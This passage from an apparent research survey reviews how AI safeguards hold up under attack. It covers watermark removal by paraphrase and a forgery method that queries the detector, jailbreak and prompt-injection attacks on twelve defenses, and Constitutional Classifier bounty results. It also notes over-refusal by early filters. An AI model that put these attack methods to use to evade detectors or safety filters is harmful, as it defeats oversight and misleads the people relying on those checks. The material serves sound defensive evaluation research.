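Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark, and gave prizes to those who did it best while keeping the meaning. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark in the students' versions. GPT-3.5 and DIPPER were less effective than the students at removing it. The detector's AUROC was still above 0.9 after either model had rewritten a 600-token text.

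Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue from this that paraphrasing dilutes a watermark without removing it, because people and models reuse phrases from the original. They also tested long human documents in which machine text made up only a tenth of the total. The database search did poorly on these, but a watermark detector that looks for the most suspicious stretch improved as the documents got longer.

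This is less reassuring when $\varepsilon$ is small, and a better paraphraser can reduce $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the formula requires 40,000 tokens, about half a novel. The students also rewrote each passage only once, and the AUROC figures for the machine paraphrases average over all false positive rates, including ones that no school or publisher would tolerate.

### Watermarks in the Sand

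Hanlin Zhang and colleagues went further in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), arguing that no watermark can survive every attacker who is willing to keep rewriting. They call a watermark strong if nobody can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text, and show that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt.
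- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality.
- A long series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The attack makes a random change, keeps it if the text is still good, undoes it if not, and repeats. This is a random walk among good answers. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all of them and has almost nothing to do with where it started. If $\epsilon$ is the remaining difference from a truly random choice, then

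$$\Pr[\text{detector flags the final text}] \le \text{false positive rate} + \epsilon$$

A usable detector has a low false positive rate, so it must miss most of these texts. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The attacker's models can also be weaker than the watermarked one, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one.

Each assumption can fail. A person who can't tell whether a long proof or a legal argument is sound can't reject the changes that spoil it. Some prompts have only a few good answers, with no path of small changes between them, though such answers also leave little room for a watermark's signal. The argument also gives no practical limit on how many steps the walk takes. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, such an attack preserves quality but not meaning, so the final text may be a good essay that makes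 different points. That would suit a student with an open-ended assignment but not someone spreading a particular false story.

### Tests from 2026

Luan and colleagues directly tested whether watermarks still withstand a single paraphrase. Their detector caught 99.4% of intact 200-token watermarked texts at a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000. They then had GPT-3.5 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrase watermarked texts. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a thousand times more lenient, the detector caught fewer than 10% of either model's paraphrases at every context length.

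They tested other published watermarks too, and none remained reliably detectable. Two were the green-list versions that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had studied. With GPT-3.5 and the same paraphrasing setup, these were harder to detect than in the 2023 results. The rewritten green-list texts were about as long as the originals, so a loss of length doesn't explain the difference. The two studies used different models to generate the text, and other settings differed too, so a detection rate from one may not apply to the other.

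#### Removal and text quality

Ng and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to damage a text to remove its watermark. They attacked 100 texts marked with each of three watermarks: SynthID-Text, a green-list method by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues that uses one fixed list at every position, and a method that hides a cryptographic signature in the text. The strongest attack used Pegasus, a paraphrasing model released before ChatGPT. The similarity and error figures in the table are for the fixed green list.

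| Attack | Fixed green list, mean $z$ | SynthID-Text, mean score | Similarity to original | Language errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.563 | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 7.31 | 0.512 | 0.92 | 9.5 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 5.46 | 0.510 | 0.90 | 30.9 |
| Translation to German and back | 6.30 | 0.526 | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| Pegasus paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.538 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
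| Text that never had a watermark | −0.52 | 0.501 | – | 1.4 |

Ng and colleagues report that paraphrasing with Pegasus removed the fixed green-list watermark from 23% of texts and the SynthID-Text watermark from 14%. They counted a watermark as removed only if $z$ fell below 0 or the SynthID-Text score fell below 0.5. These rates are too low, because some texts that never had a watermark would score above those cutoffs. The highest $z$ after a Pegasus paraphrase was 3.54, so none of the 100 texts would have been detected at the usual threshold of 4.

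Swapping words weakened the fixed green list much less than it weakened SynthID-Text, which depends on context. With a fixed list, each word keeps its colour wherever it appears, and $z$ fell by only 13%. SynthID-Text lost about 80% of its margin over ordinary text. But a fixed list is also the easiest kind for an attacker to learn, because green words are more common throughout the model's output.

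Ng and colleagues conclude that removing a watermark always reduces quality somewhat. For the fixed green list, however, the crudest attack did the most visible damage and left most of the signal in place. Pegasus removed nearly all the signal and left fewer errors than the original had, though some similarity was lost. If Pegasus also shortened the texts, that would lower both the error count and $z$, so more content may have been lost than the table suggests.

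The signature method failed against every attack on every text. Its detector has to recover the signature exactly, and swapping a few words is enough to corrupt it.

#### A watermark built to survive deletion

*RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed to survive when parts of the text are missing. It uses Reed–Muller codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recognize it despite damage. A secret key sorts the vocabulary into 17 bins, and the code specifies which bin the model should favour at each position. The bin numbers follow a simple polynomial along many sets of evenly spaced positions. The detector samples sets of 12 tokens and checks, for each set, whether at least 10 tokens fit such a polynomial. Deleting a paragraph destroys some of these sets but leaves others intact.

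The table compares it with the standard green list on 500-token texts, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Change to the text | Green list | Reed–Muller code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Deleting a continuous block | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 69.5% | 86.6% |
| Having the model insert emojis, then deleting them | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 12.2% | 8.3% |

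The emoji attack defeats the green list because the model chose every word with an emoji in front of it, so deleting the emojis changes every word's context. The Reed–Muller code withstands this attack well because its bins don't depend on neighbouring words and the remaining words are still evenly spaced.

The new method's detection rate averaged 82.5% across unaltered text and six attacks, compared with 67.6% for the green list. That average describes accidental damage quite well, but someone trying to hide the text's origin will choose the paraphrase, and the new method did slightly worse against that attack than the one it was meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge paraphrasing as the new method's main limitation.

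### Text that nobody has rewritten

Paraphrasing defeats these watermarks when a writer is determined to evade detection, much as adaptive attacks broke the image defenses. But a lot of machine text reaches readers unchanged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using watermarks to track it where nobody is trying to evade detection. For example, an organization could check its own reports for undeclared use of a model.

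This is worthwhile because the false positive rate is very low. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are intact texts from a watermarked model. At Luan and colleagues' rates, a detector would flag about 9,940 of those and about ten of the other 990,000. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, DetectGPT's best detection rate was 74.9% with 1% false positives. At those rates it would flag 7,490 of the model's texts and 9,900 of the other documents, so most of the documents it flagged would be false positives.

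A detector's nominal false-positive rate has to hold in practice. On a million texts without a watermark, where the theory predicted ten false positives, Luan and colleagues' detector produced six, the simplest green-list version produced ten, and another version produced 136. Repetition is one known cause of such errors, because a phrase that happens to be green counts each time it appears. A detector can avoid this by counting each phrase once.

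A positive result means that the text fits the secret key far better than chance would explain. It does not identify the author or show how they used the model, which they may only have asked to polish a draft. If someone has forged the watermark, the model may not have been used at all, and forgery is easy for anyone who can query the detector about individual words. At each step, Luan and colleagues took the two most likely next tokens from an ordinary model and queried the detector about one. If it was red, they queried the other. They chose a green token whenever they found one. About three-quarters of the tokens in the finished texts were green. The detector classified all 1,000 forgeries as watermarked, and they read almost as fluently as genuine watermarked text.

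Keeping the detector private would make forgery harder, but an organization would then have to send confidential documents to the company that holds the key and trust its answer. Luan and colleagues designed their system, VOW, to avoid this. The company computes the colours from encrypted queries and proves that it used the right key, so it never sees the text and can't fake the result. But the encryption also makes it harder for the company to notice someone building a forgery one word at a time.

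A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the text may have come from a person, a model without a watermark, or a watermarked model whose output was too short, too predictable or too heavily edited for the signal to show.

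## Evaluation errors that recur across all these safeguards

Breaking a safeguard can take an expert weeks, but a reader can find many of the mistakes behind the disproved claims in the original papers, without running an attack. The broadest evidence on these mistakes comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for someone else, to make the model act for the attacker instead.

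### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. The first uses gradients to choose words, the second trains a language model by trial and error to write better attacks, and the third has a language model keep rewriting the most promising attempts. The fourth came from more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

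Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks did far better:

| How the defense works | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions telling the model what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Trains the model on attacks or harmful text | Circuit breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta SecAlign 96% |
| Filters text with a separate classifier | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
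| Runs a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defense. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time once the attacker had the paper and the code.

PIGuard is the main exception, but it interfered with ordinary tasks. The results for the filters come from an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no defense, the search always succeeded, and the agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the search succeeded 71% of the time, and the agent completed only 39% of its tasks.

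The model also mattered. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting. With about 80 test cases, that gap is too large to be sampling noise, so Spotlighting may have helped there. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human figure pools everyone who tried, while the search had only one run per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

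The twelve defenses are not a random sample. The group left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most scenarios.

### Six warning signs

The signs below show that the evidence for a safeguard is weak. A safeguard with several of them may still turn out to work.

#### Only fixed attacks

One recurring error is to test a defense with attacks from earlier papers, often at default settings, without explaining how they were adapted to that defense. The result shows how well the defense stops attacks developed against other models, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. The ready-made attack that Nasr and colleagues took from a standard benchmark never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. Any defense tested that way on that model would have looked perfect, with an attack success rate of 0%,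 so a reader should first check how often the same attack succeeds on the undefended model.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much an evaluation can miss if it tests only a single opening attempt. In 21 scenarios, attacks on recent models succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacking model could read each reply and change its approach over 15 rounds. Some of that increase comes from having more attempts, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time without any adaptation.

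Using several attacks doesn't help much if they all pursue the same goal. Many automated attacks try to make a model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes R2D2, a model trained against GCG. It held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

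#### An unconstrained attack that fails

Some evaluations report a low success rate for an attacker with almost no limits, as with the original embedding attack on circuit breakers. Such an attacker should nearly always succeed, so a low rate probably means the search for an attack went wrong.

Small evaluation errors can lower an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on one Llama model with several reasonable setups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. On an older Llama model, mishandling a single invisible space character reduced the attack's success by 28%.

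An evaluator can check an attack by running it where success is known to be possible. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) does this for text by first using brute force to find a prompt that makes the model write a rare string, then running the attack over the same set of possible prompts. That set contains at least one solution, so an attack that finds none is flawed. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. An attacker with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything, so if long training on the forbidden subject achieves nothing, the training itself may have broken down, as it did against TAR.

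#### One random seed

The paper gives one success rate, with no range and no mention of repeated runs. RepNoise and TAR both looked much stronger in single runs than in the best of five.

Small test sets add more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 requests. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. A result of zero is uncertain too. If a safeguard fails on 6% of requests, the chance that it gets through 50 of them without a failure is

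$$(1-0.06)^{50} \approx 4.5\%$$

so a perfect score on 50 requests can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 20.

Many tests also make the model choose its most likely next word every time. Deployed chatbots choose with some randomness, so an attacker can ask the same question repeatedly until a harmful answer comes up.

#### Resistance that comes from a damaged model

One recurring error is to use only a multiple-choice exam to check that the model is still useful, or not to check at all. An attack can then fail only because the model no longer does anything well. TAR is the clearest earlier case. PIGuard had the same effect on a whole system, because an agent that abandons half its work also carries out fewer of an attacker's instructions.

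Some damage from safeguards doesn't appear on standard tests of ability. Tang and Khanna found that some methods for removing deceptive answers taught the model to ignore its system prompt, including harmless instructions and requests to keep secrets. A good paper therefore includes the model's written answers to harmless questions close to the forbidden subject and reports the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

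#### An automatic judge that nobody checked

The paper says that a language model decided which answers were harmful, but doesn't say how often people agreed with it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But those flagged answers determine an attack's reported success. In one comparison, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request fell from first place to last after the researchers corrected for false positives.

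That kind of error makes a safeguard look worse than it is. Harmful answers that the judge misses matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on a safeguard, but the study did not measure them. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A safeguard that changes how a model writes could therefore appear to reduce harm without doing so. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a defense uses the judge as a filter. It blocks everything the judge would flag, so it gets a perfect score even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge misses.

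Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense. The sample should include both answers the judge passed and answers it flagged. Automated attacks need the same check, because they can learn to exploit the scoring. In Nasr and colleagues' tests against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, so the higher score was weak evidence about the defense.

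#### A benchmark in place of the capability

One recurring error is to make a claim about knowledge, deletion or safety in the abstract but measure something easier in the experiments. RMU's low WMDP score was taken as evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. The first TAR release scored much higher on the same questions when they were asked in a chat format. In deletion audits, an average over all the records can be treated as a measure of each person's privacy.

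Averages over tasks have the same problem. In Jain and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. A company using either model for that kind of task would need the result for that scenario.

### Why language models are harder to test

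Some of these errors are easier to make with language models than with image classifiers. Rando and colleagues give three main reasons.

A successful attack is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier either gives the wrong label or doesn't, but even people need expertise to judge reliably whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear which attacks should count. Asking a model to repeat a harmful paragraph the user supplied produces harmful text but reveals no meaningful weakness.

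Automated attacks are weaker against language models than against image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but can't change a word by such a small amount. The attacker also has no formula for how harmful a reply is, so the search usually aims for a substitute, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to the request, and a model can begin that way and still refuse. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues considered people better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

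Testing these safeguards takes more computation than testing earlier adversarial defenses did. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, with its usual settings, runs the model about 256,000 times for a single harmful request. Fine-tuning attacks have many more settings that a tester can get wrong. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another group may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

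Rando and colleagues also argue that it is still hard to establish that a chatbot will never give away harmful content, because a user can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that the defender's job has become simpler because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content in every context, while a classifier has to label every picture correctly.

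### What a failed attack is worth now

These differences make a failed automated attack weaker evidence than it was for an image classifier in 2018, and Nasr and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how much weaker. People had shown that all 29 scenarios were breakable, so the automated search missed 31% of the weaknesses known to exist. If an attack finds a real weakness with probability $s$, then its failure changes the odds that a weakness exists as follows:

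$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - s)$$

Suppose there was a 50% chance that the scenario was breakable before testing. After one failed attack with $s = 0.69$, that chance is still 24%. If the attack found 99% of weaknesses, as a well-tuned gradient search might on an undisguised image classifier, it would be 1%.

The 69% figure applies to one search method on one set of tasks. Combining different attackers can raise it. In Jain and colleagues' tests, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Repeating the same attack helps less than the formula suggests, because the runs may all miss the same weaknesses.

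Failed attacks were not always strong evidence in the past either, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout randomization showed. Some tests of language models, however, are still quite informative. Deeb and Roger confirmed that their retraining attack could recover knowledge they knew was in the model, and an attack that fails after such a check is much stronger evidence than GCG failing with default settings.

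As attackers improve, a failed attack also becomes weaker evidence that a safeguard works. A safeguard that resisted every automated attack in 2024 has not been tested against the attacks available now. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defenses on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. *Claudini* (2026) reported that attack methods designed by AI agents succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open-weight safety filter, compared with 48% for the best existing method, and 100% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 82%.

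### One pattern or several?

Nasr and colleagues describe broken image defenses, unlearning methods and privacy defenses as part of one trend. The table compares the causes for the safeguards covered so far.

| Safeguard | Weakness in the original tests | Does the model keep what the attacker wants? | Other causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | Standard GCG on two questions | Yes, almost all of the knowledge | Noise that blocks common attacks and probes |
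| Tamper resistance (TAR, RepNoise) | Attacks chosen by the designers, with little variation | Probably | Unstable training that depends on the seed |
| Circuit breakers | General-purpose attacks | Yes | Probably other internal routes to the same text |
| Prompt-injection defenses | Mostly stored prompts or generic searches | Yes, because the user needs it too | Instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text |
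| Text watermarks | Limited edits or one round of paraphrasing | Not relevant | Rewriting destroys the signal |
| Deletion audits | One threshold for all records | Sometimes, as a trace of the record | Averages hide exposed people, and a retrained model for comparison is often too expensive |

A weak or fixed attacker appears in every row. In a deletion audit, the audit itself is the attack, so a weak audit misleads in the same way as a weak jailbreak. To that extent, all six share the same problem and the same remedy, which is for someone to design a test around the particular safeguard.

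Only the first four rows involve a hidden capability. RMU was meant to remove a capability but left most of it in place. An agent that handles email must be able to send messages, so a defense against prompt injection can only control when the agent sends them. In both cases the attacker looks for a way to make the model do something it can already do.

Removing a watermark doesn't depend on what the model can do, so watermarks and RMU need different remedies. More text can help a watermark detector but would not improve RMU. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could stop a model from learning it, but would not make a watermark harder to remove.

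Even with a perfect attacker, a deletion audit can produce a good average result while a few people stay exposed. For a large language model, it may also be impossible to say what deleting a record should achieve. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and fan discussions without training on the books. Deleting the books would leave that knowledge in place, so finding it in an audit would not show whether the deletion had failed.

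## Safeguards that held up under adaptive attack, and why

A safeguard has held up if someone with a reason to break it, such as prize money or a rival theory, designed an attack for it within its makers' stated threat model and failed. Mądry's adversarial training for image classifiers passes this test, because Athalye and colleagues tried to break it and couldn't. Hardly any safeguard for language models passes without a qualification, often because the attackers were also its designers.

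### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning hazardous knowledge, rather than removing it after training as unlearning tries to do. They filtered out text about the hazardous biology that WMDP covers, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data.

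Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of key terms that a language model drew from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the rest and removes those it scores as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training text. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

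The group then fine-tuned the filtered models on the same documents that had supplied the word list. Each of the four runs, two of which used LoRA, covered 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two processors. At 32,768 tokens per step, a run lasted a little over 9,000 steps, which the group rounds up to 10,000. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the group estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added to finished models can.

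In a second test, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no hazardous biology in it, quickly undid circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models apparently had no hidden knowledge to restore.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual benchmark, WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a model can score in the forties without knowing any of the biology. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. An attack on the models' internal representations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on this harder version. The team suspects the attack taught the models to guess better.

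#### What filtering leaves open

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. An attacker who already has the right passage gains less from the model, though it may still help them understand the passage.

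Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviors. Other groups have removed toxic text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that one model trained this way did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that answering a question about virology requires precise information that only a few documents contain, whereas being rude or compliant requires no particular knowledge.

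O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good training data to limit attackers more than the cost of extra training steps, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The tests have a weakness that the group mentions only in general terms. All four runs used the same learning rate, and the graphs show their average. TAR looked strong under similar conditions until Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule and considered the best of several runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes work of this kind as early evidence and says it is unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and several of O'Brien's co-authors work there.

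### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering requires sorting the whole training set and then training a model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a less demanding way to get the same result. In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model's predictions.

Their first experiment helps explain why ordinary unlearning leaves so much knowledge in the model. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone to show what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions almost exactly matched the English-only model's on text in both languages. Its output suggested it had forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

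Next, a student with random starting weights was trained to copy the same English-only model. This student learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers while only one has a hidden ability. Fine-tuning seems to change how the bilingual model uses its Korean without erasing it. The student starts with no Korean in its weights and learns only what the teacher's predictions reveal.

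A developer who wants a model to unlearn something doesn't have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The student learns to copy the teacher's predictions on the original unsorted text. This slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases the student came close to a model trained on filtered data.

But the student inherits the teacher's faults. In an arithmetic version, the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. A teacher that had unlearned with RMU got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. A teacher trained to be as uncertain as possible about multiplication and division scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was harder to retrain.

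#### Paying for part of the protection

Starting again from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0$, the student is just the unlearned model. With $\alpha = 1$, nothing of the old weights remains. In between, a higher $\alpha$ makes the removed ability harder to bring back but means more training to repair the rest. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

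Those figures come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters, UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge under seven kinds of attack. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. A company with its own training data could check that explanation.

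The longest attacks on the small models lasted 500 steps, about a twentieth of the length O'Brien and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the attacker's best result, but they too were testing their own method.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and use other models to monitor its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The developers use a language model to generate many sample questions and answers from the list, then have them translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaks.

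Two classifiers are trained on these examples. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

The claim covers attackers who have only chat access and want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers only universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need many correct answers in a row and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

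#### The first bounty program

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They told the participants how the system was built. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

To win, a participant had to use one strategy to get the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports described a strategy that did this. Nine described strategies that got more than six answers at that level. When the group required full detail, no reported strategy got more than five answers, and no participant got more than six even with all their reports combined.

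Simon Willison objected on his weblog that a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The reply depends on how the answers fit together. If a project needs ten fully detailed answers, and an attacker gets each one independently with probability 0.6, the chance of getting them all is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

Sharma and colleagues use a more elaborate model of this kind to argue that the filters could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. They present it only as an illustration. Real questions aren't independent, and an attacker may find the missing answers elsewhere, so Willison's objection still partly holds.

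The prototype's refusal rate is a bigger problem. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and refusing that often would by itself have stopped many attacks. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a large set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but those attacks were generated by a program. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate.

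#### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the safeguard covering chemical weapons. According to its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

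This doesn't show that the public version was weaker than the prototype, because the clean result in the first program may have been partly luck. If attackers found one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, they would still have a 28% chance ($e^{-4720/3700}$) of finding none in 4,720 hours.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were good enough, while someone trying to build a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could retrain them and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them.

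### Newer filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in further testing found four universal jailbreaks against a system of the older kind, after an average of 27 hours each. The classifiers that replaced it judge an answer together with the question that led to it. Later versions also save computation by screening everything with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious conversations to a more capable one.

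In the newest version, the first classifier is a linear probe that takes the protected model's representations as input. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier, and the final decision combines both classifiers' scores.

The table shows how the four systems did. A high-risk jailbreak is one that worked on more than five of the eight test questions. The filters' extra computation is measured relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

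| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system is the most robust because it has the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per query, but the counts are too small to support much of a ranking. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is much clearer that the last system uses less compute and refuses few requests. Its low refusal rate means that it doesn't resist attacks simply by refusing too much, as the 2025 prototype may have done.

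Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak, but one may still exist. According to a footnote, the bounty program also found none in the plain two-stage system, but experts working outside the program found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

#### Later attacks and changes

Attacks that got past the older filters had often made the model's answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively, so they were only partial successes under the joint criterion. In February 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), that produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026)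 found that this attack evaded the filters on three Claude models and reduced their ability by less than 5%.

The filters have therefore failed the strict test, though they have made attacks much harder. The institute's December 2025 report says its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one leading model, but it took more than seven hours and a new technique for another, released six months later with stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

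FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreaking techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using it would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The toolkit is closer to a large fixed attack than to an adaptive one, and the researchers warn that a skilled attacker who learns from each attempt would probably do better.

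Anthropic has also changed the filters since. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1 that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak that led to that summer's US export controls in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI had published its results nine days earlier, so they probably describe the stricter filters.

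### Guarantees by construction

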